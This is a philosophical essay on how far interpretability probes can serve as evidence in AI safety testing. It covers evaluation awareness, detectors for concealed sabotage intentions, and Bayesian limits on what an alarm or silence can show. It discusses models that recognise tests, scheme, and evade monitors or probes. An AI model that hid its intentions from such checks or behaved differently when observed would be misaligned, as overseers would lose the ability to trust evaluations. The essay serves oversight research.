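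A reasonable belief does not count as evidence, even if it is true. In an example of Williamson's, someone watches a film of draws from a bag. Suppose she has seen twenty draws, all red, and correctly expects the next one to be red. Her beliefs contradict both the false hypothesis that only the first draw was black and the false hypothesis that only the last was, but her evidence rules out only the former. A tester is in the same position if the model later admitted, for each of twenty high-scoring runs, that it had suspected a test, and she infers from another high score that it suspected one again. She may well be right, but her evidence includes only the first twenty cases of suspicion.

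On Williamson's view, a theoretical statement can be evidence, but only for someone who knows it. This condition is demanding, because a false statement is never evidence, however good the reasons for it, and people cannot always tell whether they know something or only believe it. Any statement in the evidence also has probability 1 given that evidence, so a tester who treats "the model represents this as a test" as evidence leaves the probe's error rate out of all her later calculations. Heidari and colleagues found that probe scores and written signs of awareness hardly correlate, and few testers can therefore claim to know such a statement at present.

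### The sun's core and the melting point of lead

Dudley Shapere (1982) examined what physicists call observation. Light from the centre of the sun scatters so often that it takes many thousands of years to reach the surface, and by then it carries little information about the core. Neutrinos, particles that hardly interact with matter, leave the core almost unimpeded and reach Earth about eight minutes later. Physicists detected a few of them in a tank of cleaning fluid in a South Dakota mine. Shapere concluded that physicists directly observe the sun's core in this way. On his analysis, people directly observe something if information from it reaches a suitable receptor without interference. They need theories of the source, the transmission and the receptor to know that this has happened, so what counts as observable changes as physics changes.

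The same experiment later helped show that the theory of transmission Shapere relied on was incomplete. The tank caught only about a third of the neutrinos expected. Around 2001, physicists established that neutrinos change type on their way to Earth, and the tank could detect only one type.

According to *Shapere on Observation*, Shapere's examples do not match his analysis, because his definition requires that information arrive unaltered and neutrinos only probably do. The paper adds that redefining directness by the amount of alteration still fails to give a sufficient condition. Ahmed (2025) argues more broadly, in *The epistemological status of the direct and indirect observation distinction*, that directness itself confers no advantage. In his view, the reliability of the method and of the theories involved justifies an observation, and scientists have to judge that reliability case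 by case. Neural networks support his argument. By Shapere's definition, a researcher who copies activations from a computer's memory observes them about as directly as possible, since nothing interferes with the numbers. But she does not know what the numbers stand for, because she lacks an adequate theory of the source.

Brain scans are a closer comparison. A functional MRI scanner registers radio signals from protons. Researchers use these to estimate blood oxygen, and from that the activity of neurons, which they show as coloured patches on a picture. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that what matters is whether the causal connections and the processing give researchers the right sort of access to the brain process they are studying, and that it is uninformative to ask whether this is observation. A probe gets at a network's activity in far fewer steps, but inferring "this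 model suspects a test" from that activity is as hard as inferring "this person is afraid" from brain activity.

In *Saving the Phenomena* (1988), Bogen and Woodward distinguish data from phenomena. A chemist who measures the melting point of lead several times gets different thermometer readings, which depend on the purity of the sample, the position of the sensor and how quickly she notices the melting. These readings are data. The phenomenon is that lead melts at about 327°C, a value she infers from the average and which need not match any single reading. A theory of molecular structure can explain the melting point but not why the thermometer showed a particular number on a particular occasion. Bogen and Woodward argue that data are evidence for phenomena, which are in turn evidence for theories. So in their view, a statement can be evidence even if nobody has observed what it describes.

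A probe score of 0.93 on one prompt is a datum. A claim such as "in this model, scores rise with the number of test cues, in coding tasks as well as in chat" describes a phenomenon, and it supports a theory of evaluation awareness much better than any single score could. But the errors in probe scores differ from those in thermometer readings. A chemist can average repeated temperature readings because she assumes that many small, independent causes push them up as often as down. A researcher who reruns the same probe on the same prompt gets the same score, so she learns nothing from the repetition. Her uncertainty comes from the choice of prompts and of the examples used to train the probe. If every training example of a test was written in formal English, averaging over thousands of formal prompts will not remove that bias.

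### From the activation vector to "it thinks it is being tested"

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, compare features to subatomic particles, as unseen things that researchers must posit even though activations are fully readable. The comparison is only partly right. A physicist infers what electrons did from tracks and flashes, and a better detector may show her something the old one missed. A researcher with full access to a network already has every number it computed. Two researchers can therefore agree on all the numbers and still disagree about whether a feature is active. To settle which description of the numbers is correct, they need different experiments, not more precise readings.

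The table lists the bridge principle that each statement in the chain needs and some findings that would defeat it.

| Statement | Bridge principle | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The activation vector is $v$ | The recorded numbers come from the stated model, layer and position in the text | The test used another version of the model, or the software saved the wrong layer |
| The probe scores 0.93 | The score is the agreed function of $v$ | A coding error, or a probe meant for another layer |
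| The feature is active | High scores occur when the network has registered one particular property, and seldom otherwise, in every context where researchers use the probe | High scores on texts that share only a style, or a property that shifts to another direction in long conversations |
| The model represents this as a test | The property is "being a test", and the rest of the network uses it accordingly | The feature responds just as strongly to fiction, or changing it has no effect related to tests |
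| The model behaves well because it thinks it is being tested | Without this belief, but otherwise in the same state, the model would have behaved worse | Its behaviour stays good when researchers suppress the representation and nothing else |

Getting from the vector to the score takes only arithmetic. A typical probe takes a weighted sum of the activations, as in the cat example, adds a constant $b$, and converts the total into a number between 0 and 1:

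$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot v + b)}}$$

A total of 2.59 gives a score of 0.93, which is not a 93% chance that the model has noticed a test. *Probing Classifiers* (2021) notes that a probe's performance depends on the type of classifier and the dataset as well as on the network. Suppose half the training examples were tests. If only 1% had been, with everything else the same, a well-fitted probe would have learned a constant about 4.6 lower, and the same vector would have scored 0.12.

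Inferring the feature from the score is much riskier. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025) lists common assumptions behind such methods: that a concept is a straight direction, stays the same throughout a text and across contexts, sits in a single layer, and does not depend on interactions between layers. Critics have challenged these assumptions, and a concept may also have more than one representation in the same network. In that case, a low score would not show that the model had not noticed the test, because the probe might be reading only one of several representations. Williams and colleagues also doubt that there is one correct way to divide a network into parts, so "the feature" may mean different things to researchers who divide it differently.

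The last statement in the chain, that the model behaves well *because* it thinks it is being tested, implies that it would behave worse if it thought otherwise. This is already a safety hypothesis about how the model acts outside tests, so a developer cannot use it as evidence of how the model would act unobserved without assuming the answer. It is more useful to ask whether "the model represents this as a test" can be evidence for the hypothesis, which requires some account of what representing is.

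### When does a network represent or believe something?

Machine-learning researchers often call any set of activations a "representation", which makes the claim that a model represents something trivially true, but philosophers require more. In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023), Harding gives a hypothetical example in which the language model BERT judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, and a researcher explains that the model took "waltzes" for a verb. Assessing this explanation requires knowing what it means for a model to take a word for a verb. Harding proposes three criteria for activations to represent a property such as being a verb. The activations must carry information about the property, the model must use that information to perform its task, and it must be possible for the activations to misrepresent the property.

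One way to test for evaluation awareness is to look at cases where the model mistakes a real situation for a test. A model that represents some situations as tests should sometimes make this mistake, for instance when a real user describes an implausible company. If the probe scores high in such a case and the model behaves as it does in tests, the score tracks whether the model takes the situation to be a test, not just whether it is one. If the probe scored high only on real tests, we couldn't tell which of these it tracked.

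Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, measures information by how much one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

$$I(X, Y) = H(X) - H(X \mid Y)$$

$H(X)$ is the average surprise at learning the value of $X$, and $H(X \mid Y)$ is the average surprise that remains for someone who already knows $Y$. If half of all prompts are tests, the surprise at learning whether a prompt is a test is 1 bit. If a probe responds to 80% of tests and 20% of other prompts, knowing its response reduces the surprise to 0.72 bits, so the probe carries 0.28 bits of information about tests. A count of invented company names with the same hit rate and false-alarm rate would carry just as much. Carrying information is therefore an easy condition to meet, and Yetman adds further conditions, which he considers jointly sufficient for representation but perhaps not necessary. The system must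 be able to exploit the information, doing so must enable robust behaviour related to the property, and the internal state must play a causal role in the mechanism behind that behaviour. A person who mops up milk with a map of Toronto is using the map, but not exploiting its information about streets.

By "robust" Yetman means insensitive to small changes in conditions, including conditions that never arise. This matters for safety because, on his account, a researcher who shows that a model represents tests has also shown something about what the model would do in situations nobody has tried. The reading alone cannot establish that a model represents tests, because the researcher also needs evidence about its behaviour under varied conditions. Yetman does not require the behaviour to be successful. Someone who always holds the map upside down gets lost reliably but still has a map, and a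 model may likewise represent tests and use that information to behave badly in them.

The word "thinks" suggests a belief, and Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) set a higher standard for that in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*. They look for an internal tag that marks sentences as true or false, and they set four requirements that a model can meet to varying degrees. The tags should be mostly correct on questions where the model can be expected to know the answer (accuracy). They should respect logic and survive rephrasing (coherence). The same decoding method should work across subjects (uniformity). The model should rely on the tags in producing its output (use).

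Earlier work by the same two philosophers showed that accuracy alone is a poor guide to what a probe has learned. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell had trained probes that appeared to detect whether a model took a sentence to be true. Their sentences included "Paris is the capital of France", but none contained a negation. When Levinstein and Herrmann added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even when the probes had trained on some negated sentences about other things. The probes had learned something that coincided with truth on the original list. Other researchers found some evidence against uniformity too, since the direction for truth seemed to differ between positive and negative statements about cities.

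By this standard, even a perfect probe for tests would not show that the model believes it is being tested, because it is not a probe for truth. A researcher would have to decode the tag for "this conversation is a test" and check that it reverses for "this conversation is not a test", that it stays the same when the statement is paraphrased, and that the method works in coding tasks as well as in chat. Even then she could not say what the model will do, because, as Herrmann and Levinstein point out, a deceptive system benefits from true beliefs just as an honest one does but behaves quite differently.

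They turned to internals partly because language models seemed to offer so little behaviour to study. Economists can find out what people believe by offering them bets, but this doesn't work on a model, which cannot collect winnings. That argument was stronger in 2024 than it is now, when testers can watch models do whole simulated jobs. Their other reason was that researchers can read and alter a network's states far more precisely than a person's, and this still holds.

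### Bootstrapping

A researcher can often compute a theoretical quantity, such as force in Newtonian mechanics, only by using the theory she is testing. Clark Glymour defended this practice, which he called "bootstrapping", in *Theory and Evidence* (1980). On his account, evidence confirms a hypothesis relative to a theory if scientists can use parts of the theory to compute the quantities in the hypothesis from that evidence, the results fit the hypothesis, and the same computation on other possible evidence would have contradicted it. For example, the gas law for a fixed amount of gas states that $PV = kT$, where $P$ is pressure, $V$ volume, $T$ absolute temperature and $k$ a constant. A physicist who does not know $k$ can use the law to compute it from one set of measurements, then check whether the same $k$ fits a second set. Although she used the law in testing it, the second set could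 have given a different $k$ and so contradicted the law.

The chain allows a similar test. Let $a$ be the level of an evaluation-awareness feature. Assume that the probe measures it, so that $a$ is the total $w \cdot v + b$ before the probe squeezes it into a score. The hypothesis is that the model's refusal rate $r$ rises in a straight line with the feature:

$$r = \alpha + \beta a$$

For prompt A, the researcher computes $a = 1$, and the model refuses in 10% of runs. For prompt B, she computes $a = 3$, and the model refuses in 30% of runs, so $\beta$ is 10 percentage points and $\alpha$ is zero. For prompt C, she computes $a = 2$, so the model should refuse about 20% of the time. If it does, she has confirmed the hypothesis relative to her assumption about the probe. If it refuses 60% of the time, either the hypothesis or the assumption is wrong. This test could easily have failed, unlike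 the circular check of a probe against the kind of prompts it was trained on.

David Christensen objected in 1983 that Glymour's conditions let evidence confirm hypotheses to which it is intuitively irrelevant, and Glymour revised them in response. The example has a related weakness. If the researcher renames $a$ "dislike of long prompts", the computation stays the same and the renamed theory also passes. This result supports a link between a direction and refusals, but it does not show that the feature is about tests. To show that, she needs cases where the two labels lead to different predictions, such as a long prompt from an obviously real user and a short one that is obviously a test.

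Bayesian critics, who measure support by changes in probability, also ask how much a successful bootstrap test should raise confidence in the hypothesis. On Glymour's account, the result supports the hypothesis *relative to* the assumption about the probe. If the researcher doubts that assumption, she cannot yet say how strongly to believe the hypothesis. A good fit does not remove the doubt, because all three prompts would also fit perfectly if the probe actually measured prompt length and long prompts made the model refuse.

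Epistemologists also use "bootstrapping" for a much worse argument. In a story by Jonathan Vogel (2000), Roxanne trusts her car's petrol gauge without ever checking it. When the gauge reads "full", she concludes that the tank is full and that the gauge was right this time. After many such readings, she concludes that the gauge is reliable. A tester makes the same argument if she infers from a probe's score of 0.93 that the model suspected a test, and then counts the run as a success for the probe. Glymour's conditions rule out this kind of argument, because no reading could have counted against the gauge.

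### Counting the same evidence twice

If theoretical statements can be evidence, a report may list "the probe scored high" and "the model represented the run as a test" as separate findings, even though its writers inferred the second from the first. A reader who counts both will overestimate the support. As an example with invented numbers, let $H$ be the hypothesis that a model's good conduct in a test would not carry over to ordinary use, with a prior probability of 0.3. Let $C$ be the theoretical statement that the model represented the run as a test, with a probability of 0.8 if $H$ is true and 0.4 if it is false. Let $R$ be a high probe score, with a probability of 0.9 if $C$ is true and 0.3 if it is false, whether or not $H$ is true.

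The tester has seen only the score. If $H$ is true, its probability is $0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.3 = 0.78$. If $H$ is false, it is $0.4 \times 0.9 + 0.6 \times 0.3 = 0.54$. So the probability of $H$ should rise to

$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.78}{0.3 \times 0.78 + 0.7 \times 0.54} \approx 0.38$$

If she treats the construct as known, she gets a higher figure, because she has dropped the probe's errors:

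$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.8}{0.3 \times 0.8 + 0.7 \times 0.4} \approx 0.46$$

And if she multiplies in both the score and the construct, as though they were independent findings, she gets

$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.78 \times 0.8}{0.3 \times 0.78 \times 0.8 + 0.7 \times 0.54 \times 0.4} \approx 0.55$$

The 46% would be correct if she knew from some other source that the model had represented the run as a test. The score would then add no evidence about $H$, since in this example it bears on $H$ only through the construct. Here the mistake makes the tester too suspicious. If the score were low and she inferred that "the model did not suspect a test", the same mistake would make a clean record look more reassuring than it is.

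The tester can still cite the construct as evidence, provided she gives it the probability that the readings justify and does not count the readings a second time. Similarly, Bogen and Woodward's chemist can cite the melting point of lead in support of a theory without citing her thermometer readings again as further support. The tester can also add evidence for the construct that does not come from the probe, such as the model's answer when asked afterwards whether it was being tested. How much this adds depends on whether the two methods tend to go wrong in the same runs.

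Double counting is harder to spot when a construct was defined partly by behaviour. Suppose researchers labelled an entry in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary "test" because it was active whenever models remarked on being tested. In a new run, the entry is active and the model makes such a remark. These are not two independent signs that the model is aware of being tested, because the label was based on remarks of this kind.

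## How much can an internal reading change the probability that a model is safe?

A tester who accepts a probe score as evidence still has to decide how much it should change her mind. Bayesian confirmation theory treats degrees of belief as probabilities and gives a rule for how evidence should change them. For a detector that reads a network's activations, the calculation needs only a few numbers. Testers can measure some of them but can only guess at the others.

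### Probable and supported

In the phosphorus case, "support" could mean either making a claim highly probable or raising its probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Confirmation* (2013) calls the first sense firmness, a term it takes from Carnap, and the second relevance. A positive test for a very rare disease supports the diagnosis only in the second sense. The patient probably doesn't have the disease, because false alarms outnumber real cases, but the result makes it more likely than before that she does.

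A developer who writes that internal evidence "supports" a model's safety may mean either that the model is probably safe given the evidence or that the evidence raised the probability that it is safe. If everyone already thinks the model is 95% likely to be safe, a worthless test will leave that probability at 95%. The interpretability work deserves credit only if it raised the probability.

A common measure of such support is the likelihood ratio, the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. To update a probability, a reviewer converts it into odds (10% is odds of 1 to 9), multiplies by the ratio and converts back. Good behaviour that safe and unsafe models would show equally often has a ratio of 1, so it leaves the probability unchanged. Philosophers also use other measures, such as the difference between the new probability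 and the old, and disagree about which is best. The likelihood ratio has a practical advantage here, because two reviewers who start with very different opinions of a model can still agree on the ratio for a given reading.

### From the detector to the intention to the model

Let $H$ be the hypothesis that the model would sabotage its work when it judges itself unobserved, which is the opposite of the safety hypothesis that the developer hopes to support. Let $T$, the construct, be the claim that the model holds a concealed intention in the tested episode, meaning a plan that it keeps out of its visible output. Let $R$, the reading, be the event that a detector fires, for example because a probe's score passes a threshold.

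Neither link in this chain is certain. A model that would sabotage its work may not plan to do so in a particular test, perhaps because it suspects it is being tested. A harmless model may conceal something minor, such as a shortcut it took in some code. The detector also makes errors. Its true-positive rate, $a$, is the probability that it fires when there is a concealed intention, and its false-positive rate, $b$, is the probability that it fires when there is none.

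Suppose that $R$ depends on $H$ only through $T$. In other words, once it is settled whether the model has a concealed intention in this episode, its wider disposition to sabotage makes no difference to the detector. If $H$ is true, the detector can fire because of a concealed intention or by mistake, and adding the two cases gives

$$P(R \mid H) = P(T \mid H)\,a + \big(1 - P(T \mid H)\big)\,b$$

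The formula for a harmless model is the same with $\neg H$ (not-$H$) in place of $H$. Now add some invented numbers. Would-be saboteurs hold a concealed intention in 60% of such episodes and harmless models in 5%, so learning $T$ for certain would have a likelihood ratio of $0.6/0.05 = 12$. The detector catches 90% of concealed intentions and gives false alarms in 10% of the other episodes. Then

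$$P(R \mid H) = 0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.1 = 0.58$$

$$P(R \mid \neg H) = 0.05 \times 0.9 + 0.95 \times 0.1 = 0.14$$

The ratio for the reading is $0.58/0.14$, or about 4.1, roughly a third of the ratio for the construct. If the tester initially gives $H$ a probability of 10%, an alarm raises it to about 32%. Knowing for certain that the model had the concealed intention would have raised it to 57%. If the detector does not raise an alarm, the probability falls to about 5%.

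Much of the loss comes from false alarms. Concealed intentions occur in only 10.5% of episodes in this example, so even a fairly accurate detector produces almost as many false alarms as true ones. After an alarm, the probability of $T$ is only 51%. With a false-positive rate of 30%, the ratio for the reading drops to $0.66/0.33 = 2$. The table shows how the result varies with the detector, starting from a probability of 10% each time.

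| Detector | Ratio if it fires | $P(H)$ after an alarm | Ratio if silent | $P(H)$ after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect ($a = 1$, $b = 0$) | 12 | 57% | 0.42 | 4.5% |
| $a = 0.9$, $b = 0.1$ | 4.1 | 32% | 0.49 | 5.1% |
| $a = 0.9$, $b = 0.3$ | 2.0 | 18% | 0.51 | 5.3% |
| $a = 0.5$, $b = 0.1$ | 2.8 | 24% | 0.75 | 7.7% |
| $a = 0.2$, $b = 0.1$ | 1.5 | 14% | 0.94 | 9.4% |

The starting probability matters as much as the detector. An alarm from the detector in the second row raises a reviewer's probability from 1% to only 4%, but from 50% to 81%. Two reviewers who agree about the evidence can therefore still disagree about whether to release the model.

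### A ceiling on what an alarm can show

The ratio for the reading can never exceed the ratio for the construct, and it can never exceed $a/b$ either. To see why, write $t$ for $P(T \mid H)$ and $s$ for $P(T \mid \neg H)$, and assume that $t$ is greater than $s$ and $a$ greater than $b$. Rearranging the two formulas gives

$$\frac{P(R \mid H)}{P(R \mid \neg H)} = \frac{b + (a-b)\,t}{b + (a-b)\,s}$$

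Without the two added $b$'s, this fraction would equal $t/s$, the ratio for the construct. Adding the same positive amount to the top and bottom of a fraction greater than 1 brings it closer to 1. So the ratio for the reading is at most $t/s$, and equals it only if the detector gives no false alarms.

The other limit is $a/b$. The numerator is a weighted average of $a$ and $b$, so it can't be more than $a$. The denominator is also such an average, so it can't be less than $b$. The fraction reaches this limit only if every saboteur holds a concealed intention in the test and no harmless model does.

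In the main example the limits are 12 and 9. Suppose a developer wants a single alarm to raise a reviewer's probability that the model is a saboteur from 10% to 90%. That requires a likelihood ratio of 81, so a detector that catches 90% of concealed intentions would need a false-positive rate of about 1.1% or less. The developer would also have to find an internal state at least 81 times as common in saboteurs as in harmless models, because the construct's ratio here is only 12.

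### What silence is worth

Before the run, the tester in the main example expects an alarm with probability 18% and silence with probability 82%. An alarm would raise her probability of sabotage by about 22 percentage points, while silence would lower it by only about 5, largely because she expected silence. The two changes cancel out when weighted by their probabilities, as they must for anyone who reasons consistently. If they didn't, she would expect her estimate to move in a particular direction on average, and would have reason to change it before the run.

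A result and its absence therefore cannot both support the same hypothesis. *Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence*, an essay on LessWrong, gives the example of Earl Warren, a California politician who in 1942 took the lack of sabotage by Japanese Americans as an ominous sign that they were planning some. According to the essay, saboteurs might well delay, but an absence of sabotage is still more likely if there are no saboteurs. Likewise, if a detector firing is a reason to distrust a model, the detector not firing cannot also be one.

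By the same reasoning as for alarms, the ratio for silence cannot fall below $(1-t)/(1-s)$ or below $(1-a)/(1-b)$. The second bound is the detector's miss rate divided by the rate at which it is correctly silent when there is nothing to find. In the table, tripling the false-positive rate sharply reduces the effect of an alarm but hardly changes the effect of silence. If the detector misses half of the concealed intentions instead of a tenth, the probability of sabotage after a silent run is 7.7%. So a developer who wants reassurance mainly needs to know the miss rate. A tester who doesn't know it cannot rule out that $a$ equals $b$, in which case silence doesn't change the probability of sabotage.

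The other limit, $(1-t)/(1-s)$, is 0.42 in the example, and no improvement to the detector can lower it. More runs may not help either. Suppose that 60% of would-be saboteurs hold a concealed intention in every test, while the other 40% recognise every test and form no such intention until it is over. Even if a very long series of runs made it almost certain that a model forms no concealed intentions in tests, the probability of sabotage would still be 4.5%.

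*Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) contains an early proposal, which it presents as speculative, for using the absence of an internal signal as evidence that a model is not scheming (roughly, hiding its real aims from its developers while pursuing them). Researchers would collect two sets of texts, one describing other agents that scheme, and subtract one set's average activations from the other's to get a "scheming" direction. They would then run the model on honeypots (tests that tempt it to misbehave) and count how often its activations come close to that direction. If this happened rarely and in no worrying pattern, they would conclude that the model was unlikely to be scheming.

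"Rarely" has to mean rarely compared with the false-alarm rate. If $f$ is the share of episodes in which the detector fires, the share $p$ with a concealed intention is

$$p = \frac{f - b}{a - b}$$

Suppose that the false-positive rate $b$ is 10% and the detector fires in 10.5% of episodes. If it catches 90% of concealed intentions, then about 0.6% of the episodes contained one. If it catches only 20%, then 5% did. The catch rate depends on the proposal's main assumption, which is that a direction researchers found in descriptions of other schemers also responds when the model itself schemes. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* suggests testing the method on many other behaviours to see whether it also carries over from descriptions of others to the model's own behaviour. Success would be some evidence, but the method could work for flattery or sarcasm and still fail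 for scheming, which a model has a reason to hide.

### When the tester is unsure about the construct

Ordinary Bayesian updating starts from evidence that has become certain. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, the evidence statement first goes to probability 1, and the other probabilities then follow. That suits "the probe scored 0.93" but not "the model holds a concealed intention". Richard Jeffrey generalised the rule to cover evidence that is less than certain, and Trpin, a philosopher who works on such updating, describes Jeffrey's version as a common prescription. If some experience changes the probability of $T$ to $q$, then

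$$P_{\text{new}}(H) = P(H \mid T)\,q + P(H \mid \neg T)\,(1-q)$$

In the example, $P(H \mid T)$ is 57% and $P(H \mid \neg T)$ is 4.5%. After an alarm, $q$ is about 51%, and the rule gives 32%, the same answer as before. A report that states the construct with its correct probability therefore does not exaggerate.

A report also has to make clear what its probability means. *Uncertain Evidence in Probabilistic Models and Stochastic Simulators* (Munk, Mead and Wood, 2022) examines how conclusions depend on the way people interpret the same uncertain evidence. Suppose a report rates the evidence for a concealed intention at "90%". Under Jeffrey's rule, this is the probability of $T$ after taking everything into account, so $q = 0.9$ and the probability of sabotage becomes 52%. Under an alternative called virtual evidence, 90% describes only the strength of the new signal, which is nine times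 as probable if $T$ is true as if it is false. The tester then has to combine it with how rare concealed intentions are, and she gets 32% again. Classifier scores look like the first kind of number, but they depend on how common the property was in the training data, so putting one straight into Jeffrey's rule may give a badly wrong result.

### Support that does not carry over

In the three-part model, the reading supports the intention and the intention supports the disposition, so the reading supports the disposition. Support doesn't always carry over in this way. *Confirmation, Transitivity, and Moore* gives an everyday example. Learning that someone is an academic philosopher makes it more likely that she has a doctorate, and learning that someone has a doctorate makes it more likely that she is well paid. But learning that someone is an academic philosopher doesn't make it more likely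 that she is well paid.

The chain holds in the three-part model because of the assumption that $R$ depends on $H$ only through $T$. Philosophers say that $T$ "screens off" the reading from the hypothesis. The chain also holds under the weaker condition that the reading does not count against the hypothesis once $T$ is settled.

A detector could violate even the weaker condition. Suppose testers measured the 90% rate on harmless models with minor things to hide, and would-be saboteurs conceal their intentions so well that the detector fires on them only 10% of the time, the same rate as for models with nothing to hide. An alarm still supports "this model has a concealed intention", and a concealed intention still supports "this model would sabotage". But saboteurs set off the detector in 10% of episodes and harmless models in 14%, so an alarm lowers the probability of sabotage from 10% to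 about 7%. The absence of an alarm raises it very slightly. Warren's kind of suspicion would be coherent for such a detector, but anyone who adopted it would also have to treat alarms as evidence against sabotage.

In 1945 Hempel proposed the special consequence condition, under which evidence that confirms a hypothesis also confirms whatever follows logically from it. The condition is appealing because people want evidence for "all ravens are black" to support the prediction that the next raven will be black.

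In the relevance sense of "confirm", the playing card from earlier is a counterexample. Learning that the card is black supports "ace of spades" but not its consequence "ace", because it doubles the probability of each black ace and rules out the two red ones. *The Confirmation of Scientific Hypotheses* retells a stronger counterexample that goes back to Carnap's 1950 work. Ten players with equal chances enter a chess tournament. Two women and a man are local juniors, two men are local seniors, two men are juniors from out of town, and three women are seniors from out of town. Learning that a woman won raises the probability that the winner came from out of town from 5/10 to 3/5. But it lowers the probability of a consequence of that hypothesis, "the winner came from out of town or was a senior", from 7/10 to 3/5.

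Carnap argued that Hempel had conflated the two senses of confirmation. The special consequence condition holds for firmness but fails for relevance.

The same failure can affect an ordinary detector. Suppose the tester assigns a probability of 90% to there being no concealed intention, 8% to a concealed intention that the detector usually catches, and 2% to one that always evades it. The detector stays silent in 90% of cases of the first kind, 10% of the second and all of the third. If it stays silent, the probability of no concealed intention rises from 90% to 96.7%. Having no concealed intention implies having no evasive one, but the probability of no evasive intention falls from 98% to 97.6%, because silence is certain when there is an evasive intention and less likely otherwise.

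*Confirmation, Transitivity, and Moore* discusses a zoo visitor in a similar position. An animal that looks like a zebra is probably a zebra, but its looks are no evidence that it isn't a disguised mule, since a disguised mule would look the same. The visitor may well be right to dismiss the mule because disguised mules are rare, and the tester may be right to think evasive intentions are rare, but neither learned this from looking at the animal or running the detector. After the silent run, evasive intentions make up about 70% of the remaining risk, up from 20%, and running the same detector again would not reduce the risk from them.

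### Where the numbers would come from

The false-positive rate $b$ is the easiest to estimate, because testers have plenty of ordinary episodes in which they can be fairly confident that the model is hiding nothing. They need to measure it on episodes that were not used to train the detector or choose its threshold. Some philosophers of science have long insisted that evidence that helped to shape a theory was bound to fit it, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats cross-validation in statistics as a routine use of this idea.

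Researchers can also check a probe by trying it on a network with random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a study in which a standard analysis of MRI scans found places in a dead salmon's brain that seemed to respond to photographs of people. In a similar test, the paper passes 300 sentences from film reviews through a randomly initialised copy of the language model BERT. A simple probe could still predict better than chance whether the sentences were positive. The network had learned nothing, so the probe must have picked up traces of the input words that survive random processing. If a probe for concealed intentions also detects them in a randomised network, those detections are false alarms. But the paper regards passing this comparison as a low bar. A trained network can cause false alarms in many more ways, for instance by representing a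 story about a liar.

Testers have to estimate the true-positive rate $a$ from cases in which they know there is a concealed intention, such as model organisms. A small number of cases leaves $a$ uncertain. Even a detector that misses 14% of planted intentions would catch all of them in a test of 20 about one time in twenty. The calculation also assumes that real intentions resemble the planted ones, which no number of planted cases can establish.

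Nobody can measure $P(T \mid H)$ and $P(T \mid \neg H)$ by counting, because nobody has a population of models known to be saboteurs. The figures rest on argument, for example about how often a saboteur would recognise a test and form no plan. They greatly affect the result. With the detector in the main example, a silent run leaves the probability of sabotage at 8.7% if $P(T \mid H)$ is 0.2, and at 1.8% if it is 0.95. Perfecting the detector would only reduce the probability of sabotage from 5.1% to 4.5%.

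Because the inputs to this calculation are invented, any single output, such as "5.1%", can look more precise than it is. The limits on the ratios don't depend on the invented values, though, and a reviewer who disputes an input can replace it and see whether the conclusion changes. A reviewer can't test the conclusion this way if a report states only that interpretability work "offers reassurance".

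### Several detectors

Developers can also run more than one detector. Suppose a second one has the same error rates as the first, and the two make their mistakes independently of each other. It is tempting to multiply their ratios, which gives $4.14 \times 4.14 \approx 17$ when both fire and raises the probability of sabotage to 66%. This can't be right, because even certain knowledge of the concealed intention would raise it only to 57%. Ratios multiply if the readings are independent once $H$ is settled, and these are not, since both respond to the same intention. The correct calculation settles $T$ first:

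$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.9^2 + 0.4 \times 0.1^2}{0.05 \times 0.9^2 + 0.95 \times 0.1^2} = \frac{0.49}{0.05} = 9.8$$

That takes the probability of sabotage to 52%. If one detector fires and the other doesn't, the readings cancel out and the probability returns to 10%.

Two probes that read the same activations will probably not err independently. Suppose that the second probe repeats 70% of the first's false alarms and detects 95% of the concealed intentions that the first detects, while each probe's own error rates stay the same. The likelihood ratio when both fire is then only about 5, and the probability of sabotage rises to 35%, hardly more than the 32% from a single alarm. If neither fires, the probability falls to 4.9%, compared with 5.1% when a single probe is silent. If the second probe always gave the same result as the first, it would add no information.

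For this reason, varied evidence is usually stronger. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a hypothesis that all mammals carry a certain gene. Finding the gene in tigers and elephants supports the hypothesis more than finding it in tigers and lions, because tigers and elephants would be less likely to share the gene if the hypothesis were false. Similarly, a tester may learn more by combining a probe with questions to the model afterwards than by adding a probe on the next layer. But a model that hides its intentions well might evade both methods, so she should measure how often they fail in the same runs as well as how often each fails.

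Using many detectors creates a different problem if a single alarm is enough to raise concern. The salmon analysis went wrong because it tested many points in the brain without correcting for how many it tested. If twenty independent detectors each give a false alarm in 5% of the episodes where there is nothing to find, at least one will fire in 64% of those episodes. A report that mentions only the detector that fired, with its 5% error rate, makes the alarm look like much stronger evidence than it is.

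## Should only behavioural consequences count?

Testers who know that a model has a concealed intention usually know it from something the model did, or because they trained the model to have one. People who count only behavioural consequences can therefore ask why anyone needs to examine activations.

People who think only behavioural consequences should count may have different reasons. One is that the word "safe" describes what a system does, so claims about its internals matter only for what they predict about its behaviour. Another is that researchers validate every internal detector against behaviour. A third is that evidence has to convince the people who decide what happens to a model, and perhaps only behaviour will convince them. Someone can accept any one of these arguments and reject the other two.

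### What a safety hypothesis is about

The argument from meaning is partly right. If two models would act alike in every situation they could encounter, no difference between their activations could make one safer than the other. So an internal finding that implies nothing about behaviour is irrelevant to a safety hypothesis.

Evidence for a claim about behaviour doesn't have to be behavioural, just as a falling barometer is evidence of rain even though it measures air pressure. Someone who thinks claims about a network's internals matter only for what they predict about behaviour can still accept a probe score as evidence, provided the score predicts behaviour. To exclude the score, they would also have to hold that only past behaviour can predict future behaviour, and the meaning of "safe" doesn't imply that.

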